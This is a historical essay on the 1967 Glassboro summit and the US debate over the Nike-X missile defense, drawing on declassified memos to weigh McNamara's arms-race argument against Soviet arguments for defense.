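# The 1967 Glassboro summit and Soviet acceptance of limits on missile defense

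## Why did McNamara think missile defense was dangerous?

In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. There the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told Kosygin that defenses against nuclear missiles would speed up the arms race. Kosygin rejected the idea. Yet on 26 May 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (ABM Treaty), in which both countries gave up nationwide missile defense and kept the right to two small sites each. There are several competing explanations for why Moscow changed course, and it is not clear that Soviet leaders ever came to believe what McNamara had told them. The episode also gives a rough basis for judging whether the American and Chinese governments could accept limits on artificial intelligence in a similar time.

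McNamara based his case against missile defense on what each side's weapons could do to the other's. His position sounds odd at first, because a government that can shoot down incoming warheads would seem to owe its people that protection.

### The arsenals in 1967

The figures below come from the Defense Department's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X*, a draft memorandum that McNamara prepared for Johnson on 2 December 1966. The figures for Soviet forces are ranges because American intelligence could only estimate them.

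| Fiscal year 1967 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) | 1,054 | 423–484 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 512 | 121–133 |
| Warheads on all these missiles | 1,566 | 545–617 |
| Heavy bombers | 555 | 195–210 |

The Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in ICBMs. American analysts expected it to have between 800 and 1,100 by mid-1971, most of them in hardened underground silos.

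A first strike is an attack meant to destroy so much of the opponent's nuclear force that it cannot retaliate effectively. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. McNamara made second-strike capability his standard for sizing American forces and called it assured destruction. Enough weapons had to survive any attack to destroy the attacker's society, which in the December draft he defined as destroying roughly 20 to 30 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Most of the reasoning below depends on his further assumption that Soviet leaders wanted the same capability against the United States, for the same reason.

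A MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle) system puts several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target. The United States planned to cut its missiles slightly between 1967 and 1976, from 1,566 to 1,539, but MIRVs would increase the number of warheads on them from 1,566 to 6,931.

### How a missile defense works

In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, a later version of the December paper, McNamara described Nike-X, the American system under development, as a defense in two layers. Long-range radars detect the incoming objects and computers work out their paths. Spartan, an interceptor with a range of more than 400 nautical miles, meets them above the atmosphere and explodes a nuclear warhead, whose X-rays disable the attacking one. Sprint, a much faster interceptor that climbs to 80,000 feet in ten seconds, intercepts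 whatever gets through. Its speed lets it wait until the objects are well inside the atmosphere, where air resistance separates light decoys from real warheads. Sprint alone would have left a large part of the country undefended, and an attacker could have exploded warheads on the ground outside the defended areas and let the wind carry the fallout in. The Pentagon began work on Spartan in 1965 to fill that gap.

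McNamara thought the radars were sound in principle but doubted much of the rest of the system. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, including those of the defender's own interceptors, could blind the radars. Nobody knew whether programmers could write software for every contingency of a large attack. Of the first six test flights of the Sprint interceptor, one succeeded, two partly succeeded and three failed. The Spartan interceptor was still being designed.

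The more basic problem was the number of targets. The State Department's *Circular Airgram From the Department of State to Certain Posts*, which gave American diplomats guidance on the subject, explained that Washington felt sure of getting through Soviet defenses because the defenders would have to shoot at both decoys and warheads and would run out of interceptors.

### The arms-race argument

Suppose a government wants D warheads to reach their targets after it has suffered a first strike. It owns N warheads. A fraction s of them survives the attack, and the enemy's defense stops a fraction p of the survivors on their way. The number that arrives is N × s × (1 − p). Setting that equal to D and solving for N gives the force the government must own:

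N = D / (s(1 − p))

With the purely illustrative values D = 200 and s = 0.5, the government needs 400 warheads if the enemy has no defense. It needs 800 if the enemy builds a defense that stops half of them, and 1,600 if the defense improves to stop three-quarters. In every case, 200 warheads land in retaliation. The enemy has paid for interceptors and the government for more missiles, but neither population is safer.

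The buildup could continue, because the extra 400 warheads bought to get through a defense could also be used in a first strike. If they cut the share of the other side's force that would survive from a half to a quarter, by the same formula that side must go from 400 warheads to 800, even though nobody has built a defense against it. Long production times make the buildup worse. Since missiles take years to build, planners must order enough to overcome the defense they fear the other side will have by the time the missiles are ready.

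The United States had already responded to a possible Soviet defense by building up its offensive forces. In the previous year's budget, McNamara had sped up the Poseidon submarine missile and begun buying Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, as a hedge against Soviet MIRVs combined with a full-scale Soviet defense, which did not yet exist. The State Department's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966), which record a conference between Johnson and his military chiefs, show McNamara conceding that "we have over-reacted". This is good evidence that defenses provoke offensive building, but it shows only Washington's reaction, and the argument depended on Moscow reacting the same way.

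### The crisis argument

A second danger arises in the hours of a crisis, when future budgets no longer matter. The fixed fraction p is misleading here because a real defense has a limited number of interceptors.

Suppose a country has 100 perfect interceptors and its enemy has 1,000 warheads. If the enemy attacks with all of them, 900 get through. But if the country strikes first and destroys 900 warheads before launch, its interceptors can stop the 100 fired in retaliation. The defense is therefore far more effective for a country that attacks first. An opponent may reasonably see it as part of a plan to do so, whatever its builders intend. In a crisis, that opponent also has a reason to fire early, before it loses most of its warheads.

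McNamara's analysts had calculated a version of this for 1976. They compared the forces already approved with two versions of Nike-X. Posture A would give the whole country a thin cover of Spartans and put Sprints around 25 cities; Posture B would defend 50 cities more heavily. The table gives American deaths from blast and fallout alone, in millions.

| American deaths in 1976 (millions) | Soviets strike first | United States strikes first |
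|---|---|---|
| No missile defense | 100 | 80 |
| Posture A, no Soviet reaction | 15 | 15 |
| Posture B, no Soviet reaction | 10 | 5 |
| Posture A, after Soviet reaction | 90 | 75 |
| Posture B, after Soviet reaction | 75 | 70 |

A Soviet planner would study the right-hand column. The less censored *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966) record McNamara telling Johnson that if the Americans built the smaller system, the Soviets did nothing, and the United States then struck first, 70 million Soviet citizens would die against 15 million Americans. He thought any Soviet government would have to respond to that. In these papers McNamara used the first-strike case mainly to explain why Moscow would have to build more missiles, and he said much less about the temptation to strike first.

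### Was offense really cheaper?

The attacker has some built-in cost advantages. Decoys are cheap, and if nine accompany every warhead and radar cannot distinguish them from it, 100 perfect interceptors will stop an average of ten warheads. The defender must also spread its short-range interceptors among its cities in advance, while the attacker can concentrate its warheads on whichever cities it chooses.

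McNamara's own figures, however, support the claim only under certain conditions. He compared the cost of an American defense with the cost to Moscow of offsetting it with new land-mobile missiles. If Soviet leaders thought the threat of 22 million American deaths would deter Washington, one Soviet dollar would offset four American ones. At 44 million deaths the two sides would spend equally, and at 66 million the Soviets would have to spend $1.67 for every American dollar. Yet at Austin he told Johnson that Moscow would want to restore its threat to about 80 million deaths, above the top of that scale. By those figures, offsetting the defense with mobile missiles would have cost more than the defense itself.

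The Soviet Union had cheaper ways to respond. In the 2 December draft, Defense Department analysts judged that MIRVs and decoys on the large Soviet SS-9 missile would largely neutralize the American system in a Soviet first strike, at a fraction of the system's price. They still expected Posture B to reduce American deaths to about 60 million, from 100 million with no defense. Offense was therefore cheaper for some purposes and with some weapons. McNamara's argument required only the weaker claim that the Soviet Union could afford to restore its deterrent and would insist on doing so.

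His opponents accepted the cost argument when it suited them. Later in the same Austin meeting, General John McConnell, the Air Force chief, wanted money for a new American missile, arguing that $2.5 million spent on offense could force the Soviets to spend $80 million on defense. McNamara replied that he had been making the same point about missile defense.

### The dispute in Washington

By the end of 1966 Johnson had to decide whether to deploy Nike-X, the American missile defense system. Soviet engineers were installing interceptors around Moscow for their A-35 system. It was unclear whether a second Soviet network, which the Americans called Tallinn, was also meant for use against missiles. Congress had voted about $168 million, which the administration had not requested, to prepare Nike-X for production.

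At Austin on 6 December, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked the president to start building a defense for 25 cities. The Chiefs put the cost at $800 million in the first year and $10 billion over the decade to 1976, and Wheeler said it might save 30 to 50 million lives. He argued that nobody could predict the Soviet response with confidence, and that any response would divert Soviet resources from other uses. If the Soviets turned to multiple warheads, each would be smaller, and planners would have to aim them without knowing which would arrive. Wheeler also called deterrence a "state of mind", and argued that a country that left its people undefended while its rival built defenses might look unwilling to pay for its superiority. He drew the opposite conclusion from McNamara about first strikes, arguing that a defense would show that the United States was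 not planning one.

Johnson asked whether the country would be better off if Moscow did not react to an American missile defense. McNamara agreed that it would, but called that "inconceivable". He forecast two decades of escalation that would cost each side about $31 to $40 billion and leave both where they had started. His deputy, Cyrus Vance, doubted that a program for 25 cities could stay at 25, because the other cities would demand protection too. Vance said it would be more honest to think of a $20 billion program from the outset.

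The disagreement depended on how the Soviets would respond, which officials tried to predict over the following days. In the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to a US Decision to Deploy ABM Defenses* (1966), Sherman Kent, who chaired the agency's Board of National Estimates, agreed with McNamara's main point that Moscow would act to keep its deterrent and had the means to do so. The Soviets could deploy new missiles or decoys at least as quickly as the Americans could deploy their defense, so they could respond as it was built. But Kent also gave the Chiefs some support. He thought the Soviet Union quite likely to deploy accurate multiple-warhead missiles whether or not the Americans built defenses, which means that American restraint might achieve less than McNamara's argument implied.

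In *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Katzenbach to the President's Special Assistant*, Katzenbach expected Soviet leaders to respond to an American missile defense by first speeding up their own, out of habit, and adding offensive missiles only later. The United States might then have an advantage for two to four years. Katzenbach had noticed that McNamara's forecast relied on Soviet leaders correctly judging how an American defense affected their deterrent, even though McNamara considered their own spending on defenses irrational and a decade of waste. Katzenbach still had no real doubt that they would eventually judge it correctly.

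Officials also disagreed about whether a small defense would be harmless. McNamara saw four uses for one: protecting American missile silos, stopping the few missiles China might have by the mid-1970s, catching an accidental launch, and blunting a threat involving one or a few missiles. On 2 December he had recommended building nothing for the time being. In the later draft he recommended a light system for these purposes, at about $4 billion, along with talks with Moscow. Silos are a special case in the formula because defending them raises the share of American missiles that survives an attack but does not stop Soviet warheads from reaching American cities, so the Soviet Union needs no larger force to retaliate. Kent thought that a defense confined to silos might provoke the smallest Soviet adjustment, but he did not think Moscow would believe that any American system was aimed only at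 China.

Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, feared that even a thin system would look like a new threat to the Soviets. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Hornig)*, he recalled a 1964 meeting with the Soviet defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, whose face reddened as he complained that McNamara thought he could overwhelm the Soviets with thousands of rockets. Hornig thought the Soviets were building up their missiles to escape the danger of an American first strike. He also doubted that the Soviet Tallinn system was a missile defense. If it wasn't, Moscow would see the Americans as the ones starting a nationwide deployment.

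Johnson heard the scientists in person on 4 January 1967. According to the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967), all the present and former science advisers opposed a defense of cities against Soviet attack. James Killian, who had advised Eisenhower, called anything beyond a limited first step "extremely dangerous". George Kistiakowsky, another Eisenhower adviser, said that building such a system amounted to preparing for nuclear war and would end hope of arms control. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's adviser, had spent much of his career designing defenses and concluded that they do not work in nuclear deterrence. He and Herbert York, a former Pentagon research director, went further than McNamara's tables, warning that the race could leave more Americans dead in a war than if neither side had built anything, because each side would overbuild in response to the other.

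Technical opinion outside that room was divided. The Defense Science Board (1966), a Pentagon advisory body, had concluded in September that rapid deployment was feasible and that upgrades could keep the defense effective against China and "possibly" the Soviet Union. The scientists had strong grounds for ruling out a leakproof shield, but nobody in the dispute was promising one. Whether a leaky shield was worth having depended on how the Soviets would react, and physicists had no special authority on that question. By McNamara's own estimates, the larger system would still have saved 25 million Americans in a Soviet first strike after Moscow had responded with mobile missiles. He did not consider that a meaningful reduction. Wheeler could fairly have challenged that judgment, although the same estimates left 75 million dead and Moscow could have responded further.

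By now McNamara was telling Johnson that the 25-city system, priced at $13 billion, would realistically cost $20 billion, and that he himself expected it to cost $40 billion over ten years. He called the choice about whether to build a thin system "marginal". Such a system might help push Moscow into negotiations, but he warned that once construction began, it would be virtually impossible to stop.

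Johnson had kept asking for a middle course at Austin, and he now took one. On 21 January he wrote to Kosygin proposing talks to "curb the strategic arms race", as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records, and two days later Llewellyn Thompson took up his post as ambassador in Moscow. On 24 January Johnson (1967) announced in *Annual Budget Message to the Congress, Fiscal Year 1968* that development of Nike-X would continue at full pace but that he would not deploy it for now, and would reconsider if the talks failed. This was close to what Kistiakowsky had recommended. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1967) had not objected to exploring limits with the Soviets, but they stood by their own recommendation. Kosygin replied on 27 February that his government was prepared to continue the exchange of views, and Johnson announced the reply at a press conference on 2 March.

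## What happened at Glassboro?

No talks followed Kosygin's letter of 27 February 1967. By June, Johnson had waited more than three months for the Soviets to name a time and place, and was holding back a decision on Nike-X. The Six-Day War then brought Kosygin to the United States. Israel had defeated Egypt, Syria and Jordan in early June, and the Soviet Union, which had armed the losing side, demanded an emergency session of the United Nations General Assembly. Kosygin landed in New York on 17 June to put the Arab case.

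### A summit arranged overnight

In 1983, State Department historians wrote the fullest account of what followed, working mainly from the interpreters' memoranda. Their study covers only the American side and is in the Reagan Library's *Important History Pre-1987 [Material Left for Fritz Ermarth] (1)* folder. They found that the Soviets had asked for the meeting. Kosygin would not go to Washington, because the Arab governments and the Chinese would have taken it badly, and Johnson wanted to avoid the UN session in New York. The Soviets turned down an American air base in New Jersey because they didn't want to seem to be letting the Americans impress Kosygin with "guns and rockets". On 22 June Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, settled on Glassboro State College, about halfway between Washington and New York. Time magazine reported that nobody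 told the college's president, who lived in the house they would be using, until the news was already on radio and television. The leaders met there on the morning of 23 June.

Kosygin may have had little room to agree to anything. The CIA had reports that he was losing ground to Leonid Brezhnev, the Communist Party leader. According to Time, he apparently needed clearance from Moscow just to leave New York. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, expected him only to state standard positions. Several members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, probably disliked seeing the leading Communist state hold talks with the country that was bombing North Vietnam.

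Johnson and Kosygin held three private sessions, two on Friday 23 June and one on Sunday 25 June, mostly with only interpreters in the room. Their delegations joined them for lunch on both days, so McNamara had to make his case during the meal.

### Friday, 23 June

Kosygin began with the Middle East. He complained that Johnson had gone back on an understanding that both sides should return to the old armistice lines. They had reached it during the war, over the hot line between the two capitals. Johnson denied the charge. He said the war would not have broken out if nobody had supplied the region with weapons, and used that remark to turn to missiles. He said a missile defense would cost the United States $40 or $50 billion that it could spend on peaceful purposes instead.

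Johnson wanted the two governments to announce that same day that they would begin talks on missile defense. He said McNamara had come to meet with Soviet military representatives. The two sides did not have to agree about missile defense first, he argued, because talking would itself be a step in the right direction. Kosygin answered that missile defenses were not "the root and the cause" of tension in the world. He blamed offensive weapons and said the Soviet Union was only trying to keep up with American spending.

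Kosygin may not have brought any military representatives for McNamara to meet. The guest list for Sunday's lunch, in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, has nine Soviet officials besides Kosygin. They were diplomats, press officials, personal assistants and a KGB general. None came from the Defense Ministry or the General Staff.

Accounts of Friday's lunch are thinner. The main one is a summary in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. Read probably wrote it in February 1968, after members of the National Security Council had discussed what Kosygin had agreed to at Glassboro. According to Read, McNamara urged both countries to limit offensive as well as defensive nuclear weapons. Kosygin "did not quite agree" and asked what mankind could gain from a deal that banned missile defenses but left everyone free to go on developing "defensive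 weapons".

As written, that question makes no sense, because missile defenses are defensive weapons. Kosygin almost certainly said "offensive". McNamara replied that he was not proposing limits on defensive weapons alone, which answers only the corrected question. The paper contains a second slip of the same kind. In the memorandum of Sunday's lunch, Kosygin objects to talks on "defensive systems only", but Read's nearly identical sentence says "weapons systems only". Read evidently worked closely from the interpreter's memoranda, which makes his summary of Friday more trustworthy in general, even though he or a typist sometimes got a word wrong.

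With the word corrected, the two men's positions were closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Kosygin said he would agree with McNamara if the Americans would consider "the entire complex" of offensive and defensive weapons. McNamara said that was what he had in mind, and suggested that the two ambassadors, Llewellyn Thompson and Anatoly Dobrynin, take the matter further.

Kosygin's condition was an established Soviet position. Timerbaev (2023), who had worked in the Soviet Foreign Ministry, recalled in *On Libya Antimissile defense* that Moscow told Dobrynin in March 1966 to sound out the Americans on a package covering both offensive and defensive weapons. William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, was unenthusiastic. But in March 1967, American officials told their NATO allies that the Soviet Union had agreed to explore limits on both missile defenses and strategic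 offensive weapons (*NAC ABM Briefing*, 1967). Both governments had therefore accepted in principle the idea of limiting both together before Kosygin insisted on it at lunch in June.

Kosygin still did not treat the matter as settled. He returned to a recent speech by McNamara which, as he understood it, called for an end to defensive weapons because they cost too much and favored the growth of offensive ones. According to the Reagan Library study, Kosygin called this a commercial approach to a moral problem and was little moved when McNamara protested that he had been misunderstood.

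Johnson tried to repair the damage that afternoon. He told Kosygin that McNamara was the one in Washington holding back missile defense, and repeated that the talks would cover offensive weapons too. Kosygin said he was still shocked by McNamara's claim that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. McNamara used that comparison to predict how governments would respond to a missile defense, but Kosygin seems to have heard a recommendation to give up weapons that protect people because weapons that kill them cost less.

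When Johnson pressed him again for talks, Kosygin said he would consult Moscow and give an answer. He was focused on Vietnam. During lunch he had received a message from Hanoi saying that the North Vietnamese would negotiate if the United States stopped its bombing, and he urged Johnson to accept. Johnson feared that five North Vietnamese divisions would use the pause to attack American troops. He proposed a second meeting on Sunday, when he could give Kosygin a reply to pass on.

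### Sunday, 25 June

Over lunch on Sunday, Kosygin said he was anxious to get home because he had to present a three-year budget plan. He said people kept asking him for money for construction and development, and he found it hard to explain why they could not all have it. Johnson took this as an opening to say that he wanted to cut military spending if Moscow would do the same. He said he had asked for talks three months earlier but had heard nothing since the Soviet government said it was willing. He asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives.

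Kosygin replied that the United States was spending more than $20 billion on the war in Vietnam, and that discussing budget cuts could only be academic while the war continued. Johnson said an agreement on missile defense could at least stop the budgets from growing. He had held back full development of a defense to leave time for talks, and he asked again when and where they could begin. Kosygin then made his objection about "defensive systems only", and Johnson reminded him that they had discussed this on Friday. Kosygin said that if the president really wanted to discuss disarmament, he would come back from Moscow with a delegation of experts, but that he saw no real possibilities while Vietnam and the Middle East remained unsettled.

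Kosygin did not change his position in the last private session, which ran for three and a half hours. Johnson called the arms race the "controlling" issue and told Kosygin to name a time and place. Kosygin said that Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first. On the Middle East, he wanted Israel to withdraw to the armistice lines before discussing anything else, while Johnson wanted the withdrawal tied to measures that would remove the dangers to Israel. On Vietnam, Johnson gave Kosygin a message for Hanoi offering to halt the bombing if negotiations could start immediately afterward. Johnson never received a reply. He also proposed that the two leaders set aside a week every year to discuss their problems, and Kosygin answered that they could always use the hot line.

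That evening Johnson telephoned former president Dwight Eisenhower (transcribed in the Miller Center's *We Made a Little Progress There*, 1967). He said he thought the two sides had agreed "in general principle" on cutting spending on offensive and defensive missiles, but Kosygin "never would set a time, never would set a place". He was more cheerful in public, telling a national audience the same night that the talks had made "great progress" in reducing misunderstanding, and singling out arms limitation. Yet at lunch that day Kosygin had repeated the misunderstanding Johnson had tried to clear up on Friday.

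### Did Kosygin say "Defense is moral"?

The most vivid account of the summit comes from McNamara. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, recorded in 1986, he recalled a small table with perhaps six people on each side. Johnson was getting nowhere and turned to him, saying, "Bob, for God's sakes, you tell Kosygin what's wrong with their plan." McNamara told Kosygin that if the Soviet Union kept building its defense, the United States would add enough offensive weapons to get through it. To avoid that, he said, the two sides should agree that day to hold talks on a treaty banning missile defenses. Kosygin "absolutely exploded". His face reddened, he pounded the table, and he said, "Defense is moral; offense is immoral!"

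The date of this exchange is also in dispute. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, dates McNamara's talk to 25 June in its caption to a photograph of one of the lunches. It also describes Kosygin as "bemused", which is hard to reconcile with the account of him pounding the table.

| Account | Written | Day of McNamara's talk | Soviet reaction |
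|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Within days | 23 June | Gromyko replies that the Soviets need a defense against American missiles |
| Read | About February 1968 | 23 June | Kosygin wants offensive weapons included and objects to a "commercial approach" |
| Reagan Library study | July 1983 | 23 June | Kosygin objects to a commercial approach to a moral problem |
| WGBH interview | 1986 | After a morning session | Kosygin pounds the table: "Defense is moral; offense is immoral!" |
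| National Security Archive caption | Undated | 25 June | Kosygin is "bemused" |

The caption almost certainly gives the wrong day for McNamara's presentation. On Friday afternoon Johnson was already telling Kosygin that he had misunderstood McNamara at lunch. The memorandum of Sunday's lunch records no presentation by McNamara, and no morning session preceded that lunch. McNamara attended both lunches, so the photograph itself may well date from Sunday.

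The quotation has much weaker support. Neither the sentence nor the pounding appears in Read's summary, in the 1983 study or in Time's report. Johnson, who was sitting beside McNamara, told Eisenhower two days later that there had been "no vitriolic stuff", only two or three small "blows below the belt". In a debriefing quoted by State Department editors, Johnson told his staff about a tense moment over the Middle East. He recalled that Kosygin had talked of the Arabs fighting on with their bare hands, and that he himself had leaned forward and said, very slowly, that he hoped both their countries would keep out of it.

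Interpreters usually record what people say but not how they say it, and officials tend to tidy up quarrels. The absence of the red face and the pounding from the records is therefore weak evidence against them, particularly as Kosygin admitted to being "shocked". The absence of the sentence itself is stronger evidence against it, because a Soviet premier declaring that defense is moral and offense immoral would have been stating a position, and an interpreter would normally have written that down.

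The records do contain two remarks that McNamara could have combined over the years. On Friday morning Kosygin blamed offensive weapons for the world's tensions, and at lunch he called the question a moral one. Timerbaev offers some support for the sentiment. He summed up the Soviet leadership's position in the 1960s as "defense is good, offense is evil". But he was describing a general attitude, and he published his memoir long after McNamara had begun telling the story.

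McNamara's memory was also unreliable on matters that are easier to check. In the same interview, he thought he had once defined unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union as the loss of half its industry and 100 or 125 million of its people, though he warned that he had forgotten the exact figures. His December 1966 paper gave the same share of industry but only 20 to 30 percent of the population, roughly half as many people. Johnson was already embellishing events by Friday evening, when he told reporters that he had locked eyes with Kosygin until the premier blinked and looked away. The interpreter William Krimer, the only other American in the room, later remembered nothing unusual in Johnson's behavior.

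The line is best treated as McNamara's paraphrase of what Kosygin meant. That judgment is based on summaries of Friday's lunch. Two fuller accounts, Krimer's memorandum of the meal and the Glassboro pages of Dobrynin's memoir, *In Confidence*, could still overturn it.

The 1986 version also differs from Read's summary in a way that may matter more than the quotation. McNamara remembered asking for a treaty on missile defense that, he hoped, would "be followed by" one on offensive weapons. In Read's summary, he asked for limits on both. If he made the request at lunch as he later remembered it, Kosygin had good reason to complain. The United States had more than twice as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union and would have been asking Moscow to give up its defense first and trust that limits on American missiles would come later.

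### What Dobrynin said in August

Officials in Washington were still puzzled weeks later. After a lunch in Moscow, Thompson told Dobrynin he was surprised that Kosygin had again accused the Americans of wanting to limit only missile defenses. Dobrynin replied that Rusk had also raised this with him, and promised to take it up with Kosygin at the end of the month. Thompson reported the conversation to Rusk in a letter of 4 August (National Security Archive, 1967).

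Thompson said he could not see why the Soviet government misunderstood American purposes, since the United States was not trying to freeze an advantage. He wondered whether China was the difficulty, and whether Moscow thought the Americans wanted to deny it a defense against a Chinese nuclear attack. He said the two countries were in the same position on China and that Washington was prepared to discuss it. Dobrynin agreed about China but thought there was probably some misunderstanding.

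He then said that a diplomat found it very difficult to hold his own on this question in Moscow, because opponents of an agreement could raise all kinds of technical arguments and statements that he could not dispute. Thompson took the opponents to be the Soviet military and concluded that the government had debated the problem at length.

Dobrynin added, as a personal view he asked Thompson not to quote, that Johnson had made a mistake at Glassboro and should have had McNamara make his presentation to Kosygin privately. Dobrynin thought the large audience had inhibited McNamara, whose case had been much more convincing when he and Dobrynin had talked alone. Thompson pointed out that McNamara had not finished his presentation because the lunch ended first.

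Dobrynin was probably describing something he had seen. In *The President's Toast at a Luncheon Honoring Chairman Kosygin* (Johnson, 1967), the president greets a foreign minister and an ambassador among Friday's guests. Dobrynin's version fits badly with McNamara's. McNamara remembered delivering a complete argument that provoked an outburst, whereas the two ambassadors remembered a hesitant one that ran out of time. Dobrynin might have left out his premier's loss of temper to be discreet, but he had no obvious reason to invent McNamara's inhibition. The audience was probably also larger than McNamara recalled. The Sunday lunch, at least, had 21 people, including Johnson and Kosygin. Dobrynin did not say that the audience had constrained Kosygin too, but a premier of uncertain standing would have found it hard to concede anything to an American defense secretary in front of Gromyko and his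 own staff.

Dobrynin's remark about technical arguments is easier to believe given what he said long afterward. At a conference transcribed in *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch 1994), he recalled that Soviet diplomats, including the top ambassadors, did not know their own country's military doctrine. "All we knew about nuclear war we knew from American sources," he said. He admitted to exaggerating a little about Soviet diplomacy, and most of that discussion concerned the 1970s, but he described the gap between the Foreign Ministry and the General Staff as long-standing. A diplomat who took McNamara's case back to Moscow would have been relying on American reasoning to argue with officers who controlled the information about the Soviet military.

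Misunderstanding explains only part of Kosygin's resistance. Poor translation may have contributed, since Johnson was so unhappy with Friday's interpreting that he had another interpreter flown in from Moscow for the final session. But Kosygin had told the British in February that he "fully understood" the technicalities and cost of missile defense, according to a record in the National Security Archive (1967). By Sunday, Johnson and McNamara had also told him several times that the proposed limits included offensive weapons. He may have kept repeating his objection because he didn't believe them, or because it was useful while his government made up its mind.

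### What failed

Johnson asked for a date to begin talks but did not get one. He still left expecting talks within a month, perhaps within a week, but the two governments bargained for more than a year.

It is harder to say that McNamara's argument failed, because Kosygin never really engaged with it. He condemned the comparison of costs, but none of these accounts shows him disputing the prediction behind it, that the United States would respond to a Soviet defense by building more missiles. He clearly left unpersuaded, but he had heard an unfinished version of the argument, through an interpreter, at a crowded table, so Glassboro was a poor test of whether Soviet leaders could be persuaded.

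The two failures also had largely separate causes. Johnson had asked for talks that could begin without any agreement about missile defense, and when Kosygin declined to set a date, he mainly cited Vietnam and the Middle East. Even if McNamara had completely convinced him, both wars would still have been obstacles. Kosygin would also have had to present the argument to his own government, where, according to Dobrynin, the diplomats who favored an agreement could not answer the technical case against it.

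## Why did Soviet leaders defend missile defense?

Kosygin had made most of his Glassboro objections four months earlier, in early February 1967, when he discussed missile defense in London with the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, and the foreign secretary, George Brown. A British diplomat later showed the record of the conversation to Seymour Weiss of the State Department. He could not leave it with Weiss but let him take notes, which survive in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). Foy Kohler sent the notes to the White House, calling them the "best and deepest insight" Washington had yet had into how Soviet leaders saw missile defense.

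### What Kosygin said in London

Brown asked Kosygin to consider a mutual halt to missile defenses "before things went too far". Kosygin replied that his government had taken no final decision, so he could not give a considered answer. He understood Johnson and McNamara to be asking why anyone should build defenses when offensive weapons were cheaper, and he called this "obscurantism and misanthropy". He said any child knew that offensive weapons were easier to buy, and asked what kind of philosophy was about killing people as cheaply as possible.

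Brown said he feared that defenses would stimulate people whose only answer was more offensive systems. He denied trying to encourage cheaper weapons. Kosygin said he "fully understood" the view that one side's defenses led the other to enlarge and improve its offensive forces, and he granted that defenses were costly. But he argued that defenses, if all countries could perfect them, would neutralize nuclear war and allow mankind to live in peace.

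Kosygin's main practical objection was that governments that scrapped their plans for missile defense would spend the savings on offensive weapons. Wilson answered that Britain would not, but Kosygin thought such spending followed from the general logic of the situation.

This objection is better than the remark about misanthropy because it rests on a different account of how governments buy weapons. McNamara assumed that a government buys enough warheads to get a chosen number through. In the earlier example, where a first strike destroyed half the force, a defense that stopped half of the surviving warheads raised the number a government had to own from 400 to 800, so a ban would remove the reason for owning the extra 400. Kosygin assumed that a military establishment spends whatever budget it has. If it spent 40 percent on interceptors and 60 percent on missiles, a ban would lead it to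 spend everything on missiles, and the other side's population would face more of them with no protection.

Neither account was obviously right in 1967. McNamara set the size of American forces to meet a target, but he had also bought multiple warheads to overcome a Soviet defense that did not yet exist. Sherman Kent of the CIA thought Moscow quite likely to deploy such warheads whatever the Americans did about defense. The disagreement mattered less in practice than it might seem, because limits on both offensive and defensive weapons would also have met Kosygin's objection.

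Kosygin did not sound attached to missile defense for its own sake. Near the end of the conversation, he said he did not want to develop it because it was very costly, but that the position was "very complex". He complained that the Americans and the British had raised the question without considering "a whole series of circumstances". Weiss's notes do not record what these circumstances were.

In public he was less yielding. At a London news conference on 9 February, he declined to say directly whether a moratorium was feasible, but said that defenses which deter an attack could not be considered a cause of arms races and helped to prevent "the annihilation of people" (Anderson 1967, *Russians Agree to Missile Talks*). The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ride a Crooked Mile in Space* gives a fuller version, though it misdates the news conference to 1969. In that version, he added that a missile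 defense might cost more than an offensive system but that its purpose was to save lives.

Six days after Kosygin's news conference, *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, reported him as saying that the Soviet government was ready to discuss averting a new arms race in both offensive and defensive weapons. This version was much more accommodating than the words Anderson quoted.

### The case for defense

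Major General Nikolai Talensky published the most developed version of the Soviet argument for missile defense in the Moscow journal *International Affairs* in October 1964. A translated extract appears in the CIA's *Soviet Statements on Strategic Defensive Missile Systems* (1967), which collects more than 120 public statements made since 1960 and some private ones.

Talensky argued that new weapons had often been most effective when they first appeared, because armies later developed ways of countering them, and he expected nuclear missiles to follow the same pattern. He thought an effective defense would make a peaceful country safer and, together with strong nuclear forces, help to contain an aggressor. Only a country that did not want to give up aggression, he argued, would be unhappy about it. He also objected to relying on deterrence alone, because a state that did so depended directly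 on the other side's good will and designs, which he called "a highly subjective and indefinite factor".

The point about deterrence is the hardest to answer, because assured destruction protects a country only while the other side's leaders remain rational, well informed and in control of their weapons. It also offers no protection against a missile launched by accident. McNamara himself had listed protection against accidental launches among the uses of a small missile defense.

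The rest of the argument is weaker. Talensky wrote about an *effective* defense, and the extract does not consider one that some missiles get through or an opponent who responds by building more missiles. He also relied on everyone agreeing about which country was peaceful. An American general could have made the same argument for Nike-X without reassuring anyone in Moscow. Talensky recommended combining a good defense with powerful offensive forces, which McNamara's analysts thought was the combination most threatening to an opponent's ability to retaliate.

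In an earlier article, which Time reported while Khrushchev was still in power, he had written that there was no practical way to repulse a nuclear rocket attack. He estimated that a nuclear war would kill 500 to 600 million people or more and thought that starting one would be "suicide for the aggressor himself".

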